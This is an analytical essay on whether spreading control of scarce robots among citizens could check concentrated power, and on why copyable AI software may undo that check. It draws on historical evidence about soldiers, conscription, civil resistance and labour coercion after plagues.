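# Physical scarcity of robots as a check on concentrated power, and why software may undo it

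## What is the argument that scarce robots could spread power?

Governments, armies and economies have so far run on human labour. To hold a city or collect a tax, a ruler needs soldiers, police and clerks, as well as farmers and drivers to keep everyone fed. All of these people can strike, desert or work badly on purpose. If robots took over most of the fighting and most of the work, one person or a small group might gain concentrated power, meaning the ability to impose decisions that others cannot block or reverse. A robot here is any machine that senses and acts on the physical world under software control, including armed drones and factory arms as well as humanoid helpers in the home.

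Robots are physical objects, so each can be in only one place at a time, factories have made only so many, and nobody can duplicate one by copying a file. The scarcity argument is that spreading control of them among many citizens would be a safeguard, because a ruler would again have to win the cooperation of many people. The main objection is that a robot is of little use without the program that runs it, and people can copy programs, run them from far away and start as many copies as their computers will hold. If power comes from controlling the software, distributing the robots may spread very little of it.

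### The argument in steps

1. Rulers have depended on many people to fight and work for them.
2. Those people could refuse, and the risk of refusal limited what rulers did. History tests both this step and the one before it: did rulers who needed soldiers, or workers, in fact yield to them?
3. Robots may end that dependence. This holds only if a ruler with robots could do without the people who build, supply and supervise them.
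4. Robots are rival goods, meaning that only one user can use each of them at a time, and they are limited in number. The question here is how scarce robots are and whether they would stay scarce.
5. So spreading control of robots among citizens could restore the power to refuse. Several things could break this step. Owning a robot might give no real power over it, a citizens' veto might not work in practice, someone else might control the software, or software agents without bodies might make robots unimportant.

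The first two steps of the argument are centuries old. In *Servitude volontaire*, an essay of about 1548, Étienne de La Boétie observed that a tyrant has two eyes, two hands and one body like anyone else. His subjects supply the eyes that spy on them and the arms that beat them. La Boétie advised them to stop serving, and said the tyrant would then fall without a push. But he wrote the essay because he could not understand why people so rarely did this, so it gives stronger support to the claim that rulers depend on their subjects than to the claim that subjects will act on that dependence.

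David Hume agreed in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that force is on the side of the governed, so rulers have only opinion to support them. But his example supports a narrower claim, that a ruler needs the goodwill of the people with weapons, who may be few. Hume wrote that the sultan of Egypt could drive his unarmed subjects like animals but had to lead his mamluks, the soldiers who guarded him, like men. The scarcity argument requires the broader claim that rulers depended on many people.

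A recent essay by the blogger Borretti, in *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us*, puts the mechanism into a formula. A group has a say in how a state is run when it can fight or withhold work, and can also act together:

Power ⇔ (Violence ∨ Work) ∧ Coordination

The symbols stand for "exactly when", "or" and "and". Medieval peasants grew all the food, but they were scattered and illiterate, so they failed the coordination condition. Workers in modern democracies have both the leverage and the means to organise. Borretti offers this as a rough rule and admits that it leaves out priests, who have often had power without fighting or working. The rule still helps to show what robots might do. They could take over both the fighting and the work in the bracket, and then organising would not help people, because they would have nothing to withhold. The scarcity argument in effect adds a new term, control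 of machines, to the bracket, but people would still need to coordinate.

Several writers have argued that robots could end powerful people's dependence on everyone else. The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects that capable AI together with humanoid robots would break the mutual dependence of owners and workers, because neither output nor military strength would still depend on the size of a country's population. He presents this as a tail risk, unlikely but terrible if it happened. The economics writer Noah Smith made a similar argument about weapons in the early 2010s. In *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, he warned that once robot armies cost less than infantry, their owners would have no reason to fear everyone else, and so no reason to let themselves be taxed for everyone else's benefit. He returned to the forecast in 2025 in *The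 future of war is the future of society*, published in his newsletter, Noahpinion. By then drones dominated the front in Ukraine, but the supply of skilled human pilots limited how many could fly at once. An army like that needs fewer riflemen but still depends on people who could refuse to take part.

In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher calls the possibility that people will not go along an "implicit" check on power, as opposed to explicit checks such as laws, and he doubts that the explicit checks would be enough alone. The scarcity argument is that if this implicit check were lost, a limited supply of robots could provide another.

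### Rival and non-rival goods

Tractors and computer chips are rival goods, meaning that one person's use of them prevents someone else from using them at the same time. A theorem or a computer program is non-rival, because any number of people can use copies of it at once. A company can still keep a non-rival good such as a program secret or charge for access, and the leading AI companies do both. But the company that holds the program can use it everywhere at once. Carvalho points out that people anywhere in the world will be able to run AI applications from the cloud or download them, so geography does not limit a supplier's reach the way it limits a factory's.

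Scarce robots could spread power because whoever gives a robot away loses control of it. Suppose a country has ten million robots and ten million households, and each household controls one. A ruler who wants a hundred thousand robots for a crackdown must persuade, pay or force a hundred thousand households, or else build new machines. Now suppose the ruler gives each household a copy of a powerful program instead. The households may be able to use it to defend themselves, but the ruler still has the program and can run as many copies as the available chips allow, without anyone's permission.

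The argument needs robots to be both rival and scarce. A robot will always be rival, but whether robots are scarce depends on how fast factories can make them and on who owns the factories. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, raises the possibility of autonomous drones that replicate themselves. (The paper uses AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do people's jobs, including physical ones.) Each drone would still be rival, but a ruler with a stock of them would not have to ask the households for their robots.

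### The parts of a robot

Controlling a robot could mean several things, because different people can get access to different parts of it. A humanoid that a family buys to cook and clean, for example, has a body and some onboard chips. Its behaviour comes from an AI model, which consists of a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run copies of the model. A network link connects the robot to its maker and perhaps to a data centre. A member of the family normally issues the commands through an account.

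| Part | Who could copy it? | Who could seize it? | Who could switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Only someone with a factory and materials | A thief, a creditor or the police | Anyone who can reach the power switch |
| On-board chips | Only a chip manufacturer | Whoever takes the body | Anyone who cuts the power; also the maker, if the chips accept only software that the maker has approved |
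| Model weights | The developer, and anyone who obtains the file | A thief can take a copy, but the developer still has the original | The developer, through an update or by ending the service |
| Network link | Nobody needs to, though an attacker can pose as the maker at the other end | The network operator, a government that gives the operator orders, or a hacker | The network operator, or anyone nearby with a jammer |
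| The party that issues commands | Anyone who learns the password can give the same orders | Anyone who threatens the family or breaks into the account | Whoever runs the accounts, by locking the family out |

The family has strong control over the robot's body and chips, which are in its own kitchen, but weak control over almost everything else. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists parties besides the owner who might share the blame when a robot does harm, including the model's developer, the manufacturer, component suppliers, the firm that put the system together and the cloud provider. Legal blame is not the same as practical control, but most of these parties could be liable precisely because they affect what the robot does. The same work reports that security reviews have found risks in robots' communication links,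 software updates and cloud services, all of which outsiders could use to reach the robot.

Much depends on where the model runs. If it fits on the robot's own chips, the family can disconnect the robot from the network and keep using it, but if it runs in a data centre, the robot is useless without the connection. The recent trend does not favour the family. *All Watched Over* (2026) contrasts the 1970s, when computing became smaller and more widely distributed, with AI today, where models grow larger and run in ever bigger data centres. A link can matter even when a person controls the machine. According to Noahpinion, jamming of the radio connection between pilot and drone is such a problem in Ukraine that crews fly drones on spools of fibre-optic cable.

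The table also gives the scarcity argument some support, because stopping a robot is much easier than directing it. A family that knows nothing about the software and has no say over updates can still pull out the battery, and the fifth step requires only the power to refuse. But the family cannot stop the same model from running in other people's machines.

### Income, ownership and command

Debates about who should benefit from automation often conflate income from a machine, legal ownership of it and practical command over it. Income is a share of the money the machine earns. Legal ownership is a set of rights that a court will enforce, such as the right to sell the machine or keep others from using it. Practical command is the ability to make the machine act or stop, legally or not. A pensioner with an index fund has income from thousands of machines, a tiny share of the ownership and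 no command. A family that leases its robot has some command and no ownership, and a hacker may have only command.

Even people who buy a robot outright may not control its software. In *The most important thing about your Robot*, the commentator Sammartino complains that people no longer own anything with software in it and only license it. He exaggerates, since the buyer does own the hardware, but the gap he describes is the one between the top and the middle of the table. He wants buyers to be free to open up and reprogram a robot, as drivers once tinkered with cars. Many people may not buy a robot at all. *Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper on AI systems with bodies, describes a wealthy businesswoman investing in a fleet of humanoids while people without capital rent theirs, and it warns that the spread of these robots could concentrate corporate power quickly.

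The best-known early statement of the problem, *Who owns the robots rules the world*, was about income. The Harvard economist Richard Freeman wrote it for IZA World of Labor in the mid-2010s. He asked readers to imagine a machine that can do your job and earn what you earn. If you own it, you keep your pay and get your time back, but if someone else owns it, they collect the proceeds while you look for worse-paid work. Ownership of the technology therefore matters most to workers, ahead of how fast it improves or which skills it replaces. Freeman noted that the share of national income going to wages, salaries and benefits had already fallen in 26 of 30 OECD countries between 1990 and 2009. He doubted that weakened unions or cash-strapped governments would reverse this. His preferred remedy was employee ownership, through share trusts, stock options or profit-sharing.

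Freeman feared a new feudalism in which a few billionaires dominate governments as well as markets. But in his account political power follows from wealth, and none of his remedies would let a worker stop a particular machine. His argument also doesn't rest on scarcity, although the essay's title is often used as a slogan for the scarcity argument. He counts computers and AI programs as robots, and his main example is a recorded mathematics lecture that replaces a professor. The recording costs practically nothing to copy, and who profits from it depends on property rights.

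Most public discussion has focused on income and ownership. In *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem*, Saunders sorts the remedies offered in American politics into cash, stock and jobs. LPE Project's *Beyond Redistribution* objects that a basic income can leave ownership of technology as concentrated as before, and *The blind spot in AI distribution debates* warns that people could keep an income and still lose the practical ability to start projects and act without depending on a few dominant firms.

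Even proposals to hand out robots, or rights to robots, have mostly had aims other than spreading power. Basic Income Today's *Why Democrat Zoltan Istvan Is Backing Basic Income, Home Robots* reports that Istvan, a candidate for governor of California, wanted to provide or lease a humanoid robot to every household in the state so that people could spend less time on chores. An anonymous post, 2050.earth's *Robot Operation License (alternative to UBI)*, comes closer to spreading power. Everyone would receive a fixed number of licences, say five, that they could rent out but never sell, and nobody could run a robot without one. A factory with a thousand robots would need a thousand licences from the public. This legally created scarcity could give people a veto if they could recall their licences at short notice. But the author proposed the licences as a source of rental income, and imagines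 companies signing ten-year terms.

Some writers approach the question through gun rights. Terzian (2013), in *The Right to Bear (Robotic) Arms*, saw no legal barrier to robotic weapons becoming "arms" under the US Constitution's Second Amendment, and suggested that the right to employ a bodyguard might extend to a robot one. More recently, *AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment*, in Open Source Defense's gun-rights newsletter, extended the principle of decentralising dangerous technology to cover AI, drones and humanoids. Both are concerned with who commands the robots, but neither starts from how many there are.

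Trammell and Ho rank ways of sharing the wealth after AGI by how much control over capital each gives citizens, from cash payments up to machines with "kill switches" that let individual owners shut them down. People could then turn off some of the capital, they write, much as strikers now withdraw their labour. They also explain why a state might hand out control instead of money that people could spend as they like. Someone who never buys a robot, or sells the one they have, weakens their neighbours' protection as well as their own, and has little reason to consider the neighbours' loss. Trammell and Ho compare this with the American Founders' case for widespread gun ownership, which was supposed to protect gun owners' neighbours too.

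Trammell and Ho are far from sure that any of this is necessary. They note that rich countries already make large transfers to people whose labour the market values little, above all the elderly, and see nothing that would necessarily stop such transfers from continuing indefinitely. They grant that the kill switch may sound cartoonish and use it mainly to show how far the idea of control could go. People have discussed a related proposal informally online, in which machines would run only while enough citizens kept a cryptographic authorisation in force. The scarcity argument is young, and although its historical premises have a long literature, the step from scarce machines to shared power rests so far on a few short essays and posts.

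## Did rulers' need for soldiers limit their power?

Greek writers were connecting weapons with forms of government by the fourth century BC. In *Politics*, Aristotle divided armed forces into cavalry, heavy infantry, light troops and the navy. Only rich men could afford to keep horses, so he expected places suited to cavalry to become strong oligarchies, where the wealthy few rule. Heavy infantry also favoured oligarchy, because it suited the rich better than the poor. Light troops and sailors came from the poor, and where there were many of them, the oligarchs often lost civil conflicts. Aristotle saw a similar link in Greek history, writing that horsemen ruled the first states after the kings because armies at that time depended on them.

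Aristotle also warned oligarchs that if they recruited light troops from the lower classes, they would be raising a force against themselves. He advised them to train their own sons to fight as light troops and to give the people some share in government. Later rulers faced much the same choice between sharing power with the people who fought for them and finding others to fight.

In *Federalist, no. 46* (1788), Madison tried to quantify the idea while defending the proposed US Constitution against the fear that a federal government would build up an army and crush the states. He reckoned that no country could support a standing army of more than one hundredth of its population, which for the United States meant 25,000 to 30,000 men. A militia of nearly half a million armed citizens would oppose them. But Madison was not sure that weapons alone would be enough, and he thought the people of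 Europe might fail to throw off their rulers even if they had arms. He was confident about America because it also had local governments, which could direct the militia and appoint officers whom the men trusted. The role he gave these governments is close to the coordination term in Borretti's formula.

The best-known modern version is Orwell's, in *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945). He argued that expensive, complicated weapons tend to produce despotism, while cheap, simple ones give ordinary people a chance, though he assumed that people could find exceptions. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones. Almost any country could make a musket, and Orwell credited it with making the American and French revolutions possible. The atomic bomb was so costly that only three or four countries could build it, so he expected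 power to become even more concentrated.

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski made the idea measurable with the military participation ratio, the share of a population that serves, or is fit to serve, in its armed forces. He expected societies with a high ratio to be more equal, unless the people with weapons could easily suppress everyone else. According to Liberty and Power's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), a summary of his 1954 book on military organisation, he reasoned that the way a society organises its military determines who has "the ability to use violence". But Andreski also thought that as armed forces grow, more of society comes under a single chain of command. A large army could therefore arm many people while also getting them used to obeying.

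### Resisting and refusing

These writers were mostly describing armed resistance, in which people outside the ruler's army, such as Madison's militia, have weapons and can fight it. Such resistance could work even if every regular soldier stayed loyal, but only if the citizens' weapons were somewhat comparable to the army's.

Refusal means that soldiers who already serve the ruler disobey, desert or fight half-heartedly, as La Boétie hoped they would. Citizens don't need weapons for this, but refusal fails if the ruler can find someone else to carry out the order.

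A new weapon can weaken one of these checks and leave the other intact. A crowd with rifles has little chance against a column of tanks, but the crews can still refuse to drive at the crowd. (An autonomous weapon might remove both checks, because it has no crew to refuse.) So it helps to consider the evidence for each check separately where possible.

### How many soldiers did rulers need?

Neither version of the theory includes an estimate of how many soldiers rulers needed. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected army sizes for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. When these countries were at war, the average share of their population in the military was 1.8% in the seventeenth century, 1.6% in the eighteenth, 1.7% in the nineteenth and 3.4% in the twentieth. Madison's ceiling of 1% was already too low for a European power at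 war in his own day. The two world wars account for most of the twentieth-century increase. France at its peak had more than 15% of its people in the military.

Onorato and his co-authors attribute the change to transport. Before railways, an army had to carry its supplies or live off the land it crossed, so an army of millions would have starved. Railways made it possible to supply an army that large, and the telegraph let generals command it. In the late twentieth century, guided missiles and similar weapons let states strike from a distance, so they had less reason to send so many men.

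To test this, they took 443 observations, each covering one country in one year of war, and looked for jumps within each country's own record after 1789 (the French Revolution), 1859 (France's first major military use of railways) and 1970 (the modern cruise missile). They found no significant jump after 1789. After 1859, armies were on average about two million men larger, and the share of the population serving rose by about two percentage points. After 1970, the share fell back by roughly the same amount. Even in France, the revolutionary army of 1794 was only about twice the size of the royal army of 1747.

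Onorato and colleagues give good evidence that railways made larger armies possible. States that wanted large armies may have built railways to move them, which would make the railways a result of military plans rather than a cause of army growth. Onorato and colleagues reply that governments facing military threats tended to nationalise their railways, and that nationalised networks then grew more slowly than private ones. They also compare Britain's army with its navy, which had little use for trains. Between 1813 and 1917 the navy grew by just over 150% and the army by 1,231%. The evidence about missiles is weaker, because great powers fought few wars after 1970 and the correlation disappears when the researchers leave out both world wars.

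These figures weaken the first step of the scarcity argument as people usually state it. Rulers needed soldiers, but for most of the past four centuries they needed fewer than one person in fifty, and they needed a large part of the population for only about a hundred years. Dictatorships also fell across southern Europe, Latin America and eastern Europe in the two decades after 1970, as mass armies shrank. If mass armies had kept rulers in check, democracy should have suffered instead. Rights may outlast the bargain that produced them, or a ruler with a small army may still be vulnerable if soldiers refuse to obey.

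### Conscription and the vote

There is a better case that mass armies helped people get the vote in the first place. A government can conscript men, but it is harder to force them to fight well. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008) presents a theory in which mass armies are effective only if conscripts are willing to make an effort, and rulers may have to offer political rights in return. The historian Harold James argues in a 2023 opinion piece for Project Syndicate that both world wars widened the franchise because soldiers and their families needed a reward.

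The vote was only one thing rulers could offer in return for military service. Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017) reproduces the abstract of a paper by the economists Alesina, Reich and Riboni, who argue that elites who needed mass armies provided more public goods, took less for themselves, and tried to make the population more alike through nation-building. Nation-building is hardly a concession, since a government that can teach people to want to fight for it may not have to give them as much.

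Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, directly tested two explanations for the link between conscription and the vote. The first is that governments give conscripts the vote as compensation, so men should gain it during wars, when their sacrifice is greatest. The second is that governments fear the men they have armed, so conscription should lead to democratic reforms of all kinds, especially just after a war, when the troops come home and are free to turn on their rulers. The first explanation is close to refusal to serve, since the government gives the vote in exchange for willing service, while the second depends on the threat of armed resistance.

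The researchers looked at 1,371 country-years, starting in the early nineteenth century, in which some men still lacked the vote. In 47 of them a government extended the vote to more men by class or income. Using a statistical model that took account of income, urbanisation, economic growth, land inequality and revenue from natural resources, they estimated the chance of an extension in any one year:

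| | At peace | At war |
|---|---|---|
| No conscription | about 1.5% | about 1.5% |
| Conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

Only conscription and war together made a clear difference. Ingesson and colleagues ran the same test on reforms that gave the vote only to women, whom states rarely conscripted, and found no such effect. They also found no link between conscription and transitions to democracy, even right after wars, and no sign that conscript armies protected democracies from coups. These results fit better with the idea that rulers extended the vote to compensate men for military service than with the idea that they did so because they feared armed men.

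This result has limitations, though. The estimate for conscript countries at war is based on only some of the 47 events, and a yearly chance of 12% means that in most such years nobody new got the vote. A vote also doesn't necessarily limit a ruler. Ingesson and colleagues give the example of the German Empire, which had conscription and let all men over 25 vote from 1871, but whose chancellor answered to the emperor and not to the parliament those men elected. Canada's Military Voters Act of 1917 is a clearer case of exchange. The government needed conscripts for an unpopular draft and gave the vote to everyone serving in the forces, including nurses, indigenous soldiers and people under 21.

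Fear of revolution may still have led governments to extend the vote, even if conscript armies were not the source of that fear. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) studied European countries from 1820 to 1938, using revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to measure how threatened a government felt. They found robust evidence that this threat led to extensions of the vote, and some evidence that war did too. The two studies are compatible because a government can fear civilians as well as its own soldiers.

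### When soldiers refuse orders

The best evidence on refusal comes from research on unarmed uprisings. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared major violent and nonviolent campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. If armed resistance were the main threat to rulers, we would expect violent campaigns to have succeeded more often.

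Part of their explanation is that police and soldiers are more reluctant to shoot unarmed demonstrators than armed rebels, and can change sides more safely when the movement is not trying to kill them. An armed uprising therefore gives them a reason to stay loyal. Sceptics could reply that people take up arms where the situation is already hopeless, which would make violence look less effective than it is. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, answers that the gap remains after accounting for the regime's type, repressiveness and military strength. This weakens the objection, although no such list can capture everything that makes a campaign hard to win.

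The sociologist Nepstad (2012) reports the 2008 study's finding that nonviolent movements were 46 times more likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected. In armed struggles, defections had no measurable effect. The figure of 46 is probably a ratio of odds, because if it compared probabilities, movements without defections could succeed at most about 2% of the time. With odds, a movement that had a one in three chance without defections would have about a 96% chance with them. Some of this huge difference may arise because soldiers often abandon a government when they can see that it is about to fall.

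Chenoweth's later data cover 628 campaigns up to 2019 that aimed to remove a national leader or win territorial independence. The overall success rates barely differ from those in the earlier data, at 51% for nonviolent campaigns and 26% for violent ones. But nonviolent campaigns, which succeeded as often as 65% of the time in the 1990s, have succeeded less than 34% of the time since 2010. Violent campaigns have succeeded only 8% of the time since 2010.

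Chenoweth thinks the decline owes more to changes in the movements themselves than to governments, which have learned to infiltrate them and provoke violence. The average campaign's peak participation fell from 2.7% of a country's population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. Organisers relied more on street demonstrations and less on general strikes and other forms of noncooperation. Social media let them gather a crowd quickly, often before they had built an organisation that could plan or negotiate, and also made them easier to watch. More than half of recent campaigns had a violent fringe, compared with about a third in earlier decades.

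Governments depended on human soldiers and police about as much in the 2010s as in the 1990s, so the decline suggests that this dependence does not restrain a ruler by itself. Soldiers are more likely to refuse an order they don't want to carry out when it is directed against a large, disciplined movement.

### Armies that did not limit their rulers

European history counts against Orwell's rule. Foot soldiers with guns dominated European battlefields for about three centuries before most men could vote. Louis XIV of France was about as close to an absolute monarch as Europe produced, and his army in the 1690s had about 362,000 men, compared with the 55,000 that his grandfather Henri IV thought he needed in 1610. Muskets were cheap and simple, but the king's officers decided who carried them and how they were used.

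It also mattered who the soldiers were. Onorato and colleagues describe how recruiters looked for men poor enough to accept very low pay, and how armies punished desertion severely. When states turned to conscription, they usually let better-off families buy a replacement or claim an exemption. In most of Europe this lasted until the late nineteenth century. Rulers could therefore raise large armies without needing much from the people with the most political influence.

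Conscription did not force twentieth-century dictators to share power. Reason's *Marxists* (1985) points out that communist states kept unusually large forces for their populations, even where they had nobody to invade. Mongolia, which lay between the Soviet Union and China, was an extreme example. By Andreski's measure, these societies should have been fairly equal. They may have been in some material respects, but their armies did not give ordinary people a say in government. Argentina had conscription for most of the century, and its armed forces overthrew elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976. In Chile, conscripts helped carry out the 1973 coup.

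Ingesson and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that conscripts may not object to a coup, and if they do, a well-run army makes it hard for them to coordinate a refusal. The second is that a conscript army concentrates military skill in its professional officers, because everyone else soon leaves. Conscripts did help defeat a putsch against Charles de Gaulle in the early 1960s by refusing to follow their superiors, but Ingesson and colleagues consider this an exception. The participation ratio measures how many people serve, not whether they can act together without their officers.

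The Israeli scholar Yagil Levy uses "convertibility" to mean a group's ability to turn the power it gains from military service into civilian benefits, above all rights. In his account, the participation ratio is only one of five factors that affect convertibility, so two groups could supply the same number of soldiers and get very different benefits.

### Foreign guards and slave soldiers

Rulers could also follow the other half of Aristotle's advice and recruit fighters with no ties to the people they might have to fight. In July 1789 many of the French Guards, a royal regiment stationed in Paris, joined the crowd that stormed the Bastille. Three years later the king's Swiss Guards fought to defend his palace, and hundreds of them died. Bahrain's security forces included many foreign recruits when they crushed a nonviolent uprising in 2011 with help from Saudi troops. James sees a version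 of this in Russia's war in Ukraine, where Vladimir Putin has relied on mercenaries, prisoners and people from outlying regions, and so has asked less of people in Moscow and St Petersburg.

Some governments hired foreign soldiers because they had too few men at home, not to avoid relying on their own people. Foreigners made up about half of the Dutch Republic's army in the seventeenth century and over four-fifths of the troops under Swedish command in several battles late in the Thirty Years War. Both countries had small populations and could hire these men only because they had money. A ruler who hired soldiers this way depended on whoever supplied the money. Onorato and colleagues find some evidence that states raised larger armies when they had assemblies with power over taxes and spending. A king who hired foreigners instead of his subjects might still have to bargain with those subjects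 over taxes.

Rulers' most thorough attempt to replace soldiers drawn from their own subjects was to use slaves. From the ninth century, Muslim rulers bought boys from distant peoples and trained them as soldiers who had no local families and owed their position to their master. The mamluks, whom Hume's sultan had to treat with care, were slave soldiers. The Ottoman sultans built a similar corps, the janissaries, from Christian boys taken mainly from the Balkans. These soldiers had little reason to side with the population, but they could still refuse orders for their own reasons. Egypt's mamluks killed their sultan in 1250 and took power, and the janissaries deposed Osman II in 1622, after which he was murdered. Rulers now depended on a few thousand armed men instead of their subjects, and the subjects gained very little from the change.

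Unlike these rulers, Britain in the First World War needed millions of men, far too many to hire abroad or to recruit only from the very poor. It introduced conscription in 1916 and ended property requirements for male voters in 1918. The men it called up and their families could also press their claims through existing trade unions, political parties and newspapers. Louis XIV needed many soldiers too, but they had no such organisations, and he could replace a deserter with another poor man.

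Numbers matter less when soldiers or police refuse orders. The Serbian police who ignored orders to fire on demonstrators in 2000 were a small part of the population. Their refusal could bring down the government because so many people were in the streets and the government had nobody else to send.

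## Did rulers' need for workers limit their power?

A ruler with loyal soldiers still had to feed and pay them. For most of history the food and much of the tax came from farm workers, who greatly outnumbered soldiers. If rulers' dependence on these workers limited their power, workers should have gained when they suddenly became scarce. The best-known test is the Black Death, a plague that reached Sicily in October 1347 and killed about 40% of Europe's people over the next five years.

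### After the Black Death

The plague is a good natural experiment because it killed people but left land, buildings and livestock untouched, as Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2020) explain in *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*. Local death rates also seem to have been largely random. Venice and Florence lost about 60% of their people while Milan lost relatively few, and mortality was unrelated to a city's size, density or access to trade.

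Wages did not rise everywhere or at once. In England, real wages (what a wage could buy) fell by about 20% in the first two years as markets broke down and prices jumped, then rose strongly until 1400. In Florence, the real wages of unskilled workers in the city rose by 87% between 1348 and 1350, but the authorities held down pay in the surrounding countryside and fined people who left their farms to look for better work. Spanish wages fell for the rest of the century. Wages also fell in Cairo, because Egyptian farming relied on irrigation works that too few people were left to maintain.

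Governments tried to stop workers from using their new advantage. England limited wages with an ordinance in 1349 and the Statute of Labourers in 1351, and France passed a similar law. According to Jedwab and colleagues, the English rules held wages down during the 1350s but became less and less effective. Many workers decided that a better job was worth the fine for breaking their contract, and plenty of employers were willing to hire them. Towns also competed for people. Orvieto, in Italy, offered newcomers citizenship and ten years without taxes or military service. Legal restrictions on serfs (peasants bound to a lord's land, who owed him labour) also disappeared in western Europe over several decades.

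Peasants revolted in northern France in 1358 and in England in 1381, partly because lords and governments were trying to take more from them just as their labour became more valuable. Both revolts failed. Serfdom in England faded anyway, which suggests that English peasants gained more from being able to move than from fighting.

### Why serfdom grew in the east

In eastern Europe, lords responded to a shortage of workers by taking away peasants' right to leave. Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, gave an economic reason to expect this. Where good land is plentiful, a peasant can farm for himself, so a landlord who wants to hire him must pay about as much as the peasant would earn on his own farm. That leaves the landlord with little or nothing to live on unless the peasant is forbidden to leave. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work cannot all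 exist together, although any two can.

His main example was Russia. Moscow spent 50 of the 103 years after 1492 at war with Poland-Lithuania and Sweden, and it could not pay for a large army out of taxes. It gave its fighting men land instead and expected peasants to support them. But peasants were leaving for newly conquered country along the Volga, and great landowners were luring others away by offering privileges and protection. The fighting men pressed the government to keep the peasants in place, and it gradually did so. Russian peasants were free before 1550 but had become serfs a century later. The ruler's need for soldiers, which is supposed to limit his power, led him to take away the peasants' freedom.

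Domar also considered what happens when the population grows until wages are barely enough to live on. A free worker then costs hardly more than a slave and is less trouble, so there is no point in owning people. Workers become free but stay poor. If robots meant that a ruler no longer needed people's labour, the ruler would likewise have no reason to force them to work, but would also have no reason to bargain with them.

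Domar admitted that his hypothesis could not explain why serfdom did not return in England after the plague. He suggested only that English landowners were divided, since those who had lost the most tenants would have wanted peasants to be free to move. In 1976 the historian Robert Brenner made the contrast between eastern and western Europe the centre of a famous dispute. Naked Capitalism's *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion* (2018) recounts that Michael Postan and others had argued that scarcity freed peasants by giving them somewhere to go, either vacant farms or workshops in towns. Brenner objected that population had fallen in both east and west, but serfdom had declined only in the west. He attributed the difference to the balance of power between lords and peasants, arguing that western villages were better at acting together against their lords. This is much like the coordination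 term in Borretti's formula.

The comparison is imperfect. Jedwab and colleagues report that death rates were relatively low in the central and eastern European cities with surviving records, but that rates for eastern Europe as a whole can't be estimated well. Russian serfdom also came at least two centuries after the Black Death. By then wars and migration had emptied central Russia, so the plague may have had little to do with serfdom there.

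### When scarcity leads to coercion

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, built a model in which scarce labour can lead to more coercion or to less. An employer chooses a level of coercion, g, which could mean armed guards, friendly courts or confiscated identity papers. A worker who refuses the job suffers g as she escapes and then gets ū, the value of the best life she can find elsewhere. Refusing is therefore worth

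ū − g

and the employer has to offer her only that much. If she accepts, she chooses how hard to work. Her effort, a, is a number between 0 and 1 and is also the chance that the work succeeds. Success produces an output x, which sells at a price P. The employer pays her a wage when she succeeds and may punish her when she fails.

Each extra unit of coercion lets the employer cut the wage he pays a worker for success by one unit. He saves that unit only when she succeeds, so coercion is worth more to him the harder she works. He adds coercion until the cost of one more unit equals the amount he expects it to save in wages. Anything that makes her effort more valuable to him therefore also gives him a reason to coerce her more.

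Now suppose that workers become scarce. Total output falls, so its price rises and each worker's effort is worth more, which encourages coercion, as Domar argued. But scarcity also raises ũ, the wage a worker could earn from an employer who doesn't use force, perhaps in a town. It then costs the employer more to get the same effort from her, so he settles for less effort and less coercion, as in Postan's account. The result depends on what happens to the gap between the two:

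Px − ũ

Lords coerce workers more if scarcity widens the gap between the harvest's value and the town wage, and less if scarcity narrows it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a harvest is worth 10 and the town wage is 4, a gap of 6. If a plague raises the harvest's value to 12 and the wage to 9, the gap shrinks to 3 and lords coerce less. If it raises them to 14 and 5 instead, the gap grows to 9 and lords coerce more.

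Acemoglu and Wolitzky think western Europe was like the first case, because peasants could go to the towns. Eastern Europe was closer to the second, because its towns were few and weak and western buyers paid well for its farm goods. This is a plausible way to settle the dispute, but Acemoglu and Wolitzky did not measure the gap in either region.

The model also allows for runaways being caught. If γ is the chance that a runaway ends up with another coercive employer, and G is the average level of coercion, then

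ū = ũ − [γ / (1 − γ)] G

If half of all runaways end up with another coercive employer, each unit of coercion elsewhere lowers the value of escaping by one unit, and if nine in ten do, it lowers it by nine. A serf surrounded by coercive lords therefore has almost nowhere to go, however badly those lords need workers.

Being needed can even make workers worse off. In this model, a coerced worker is better off with a less productive employer, because a more productive one gains more from forcing her to work hard. She also has good reason to avoid learning skills that are useful only to her employer.

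### Plague and forced labour in Estonia

In *Contagious coercion*, Raster (2023) tested the theory in Estonia, where a small German-speaking elite owned most of the land and the great majority of the population were serfs. Written agreements recorded how many days each household had to work for its lord, and Raster compared these records after three plagues. During the last and worst, in 1710–12, Estonia's population fell from about 400,000 to 170,000. Deaths varied greatly even between neighbouring estates, and nothing Raster could measure about an estate, such as its soil or distance from a road, predicted how many of its people would die.

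After each plague, estates that had lost more people demanded more labour. In 1732 the average estate required about 27 days of work a week for each Haken of land, roughly six hectares, which several households usually shared. By Raster's simpler estimate, an estate demanded about two more days if its population loss was one standard deviation greater. His preferred method, which uses recorded plague deaths to isolate the plague's effect, gives an estimate about twice as large but less precise.

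The effect was stronger where serfs had fewer alternatives. Estonian lords controlled access to the towns and returned each other's runaways, and in some areas one family owned several neighbouring estates. Abolition in the 1810s made it legal to move, and former serfs who moved went to estates that demanded, on average, 2.3 fewer days of labour a week per Haken. But the right to leave was less useful to people who had no money and no land to go to. Landlords still owned the land and evicted many peasants, and living standards seem to have fallen in the first decades after abolition.

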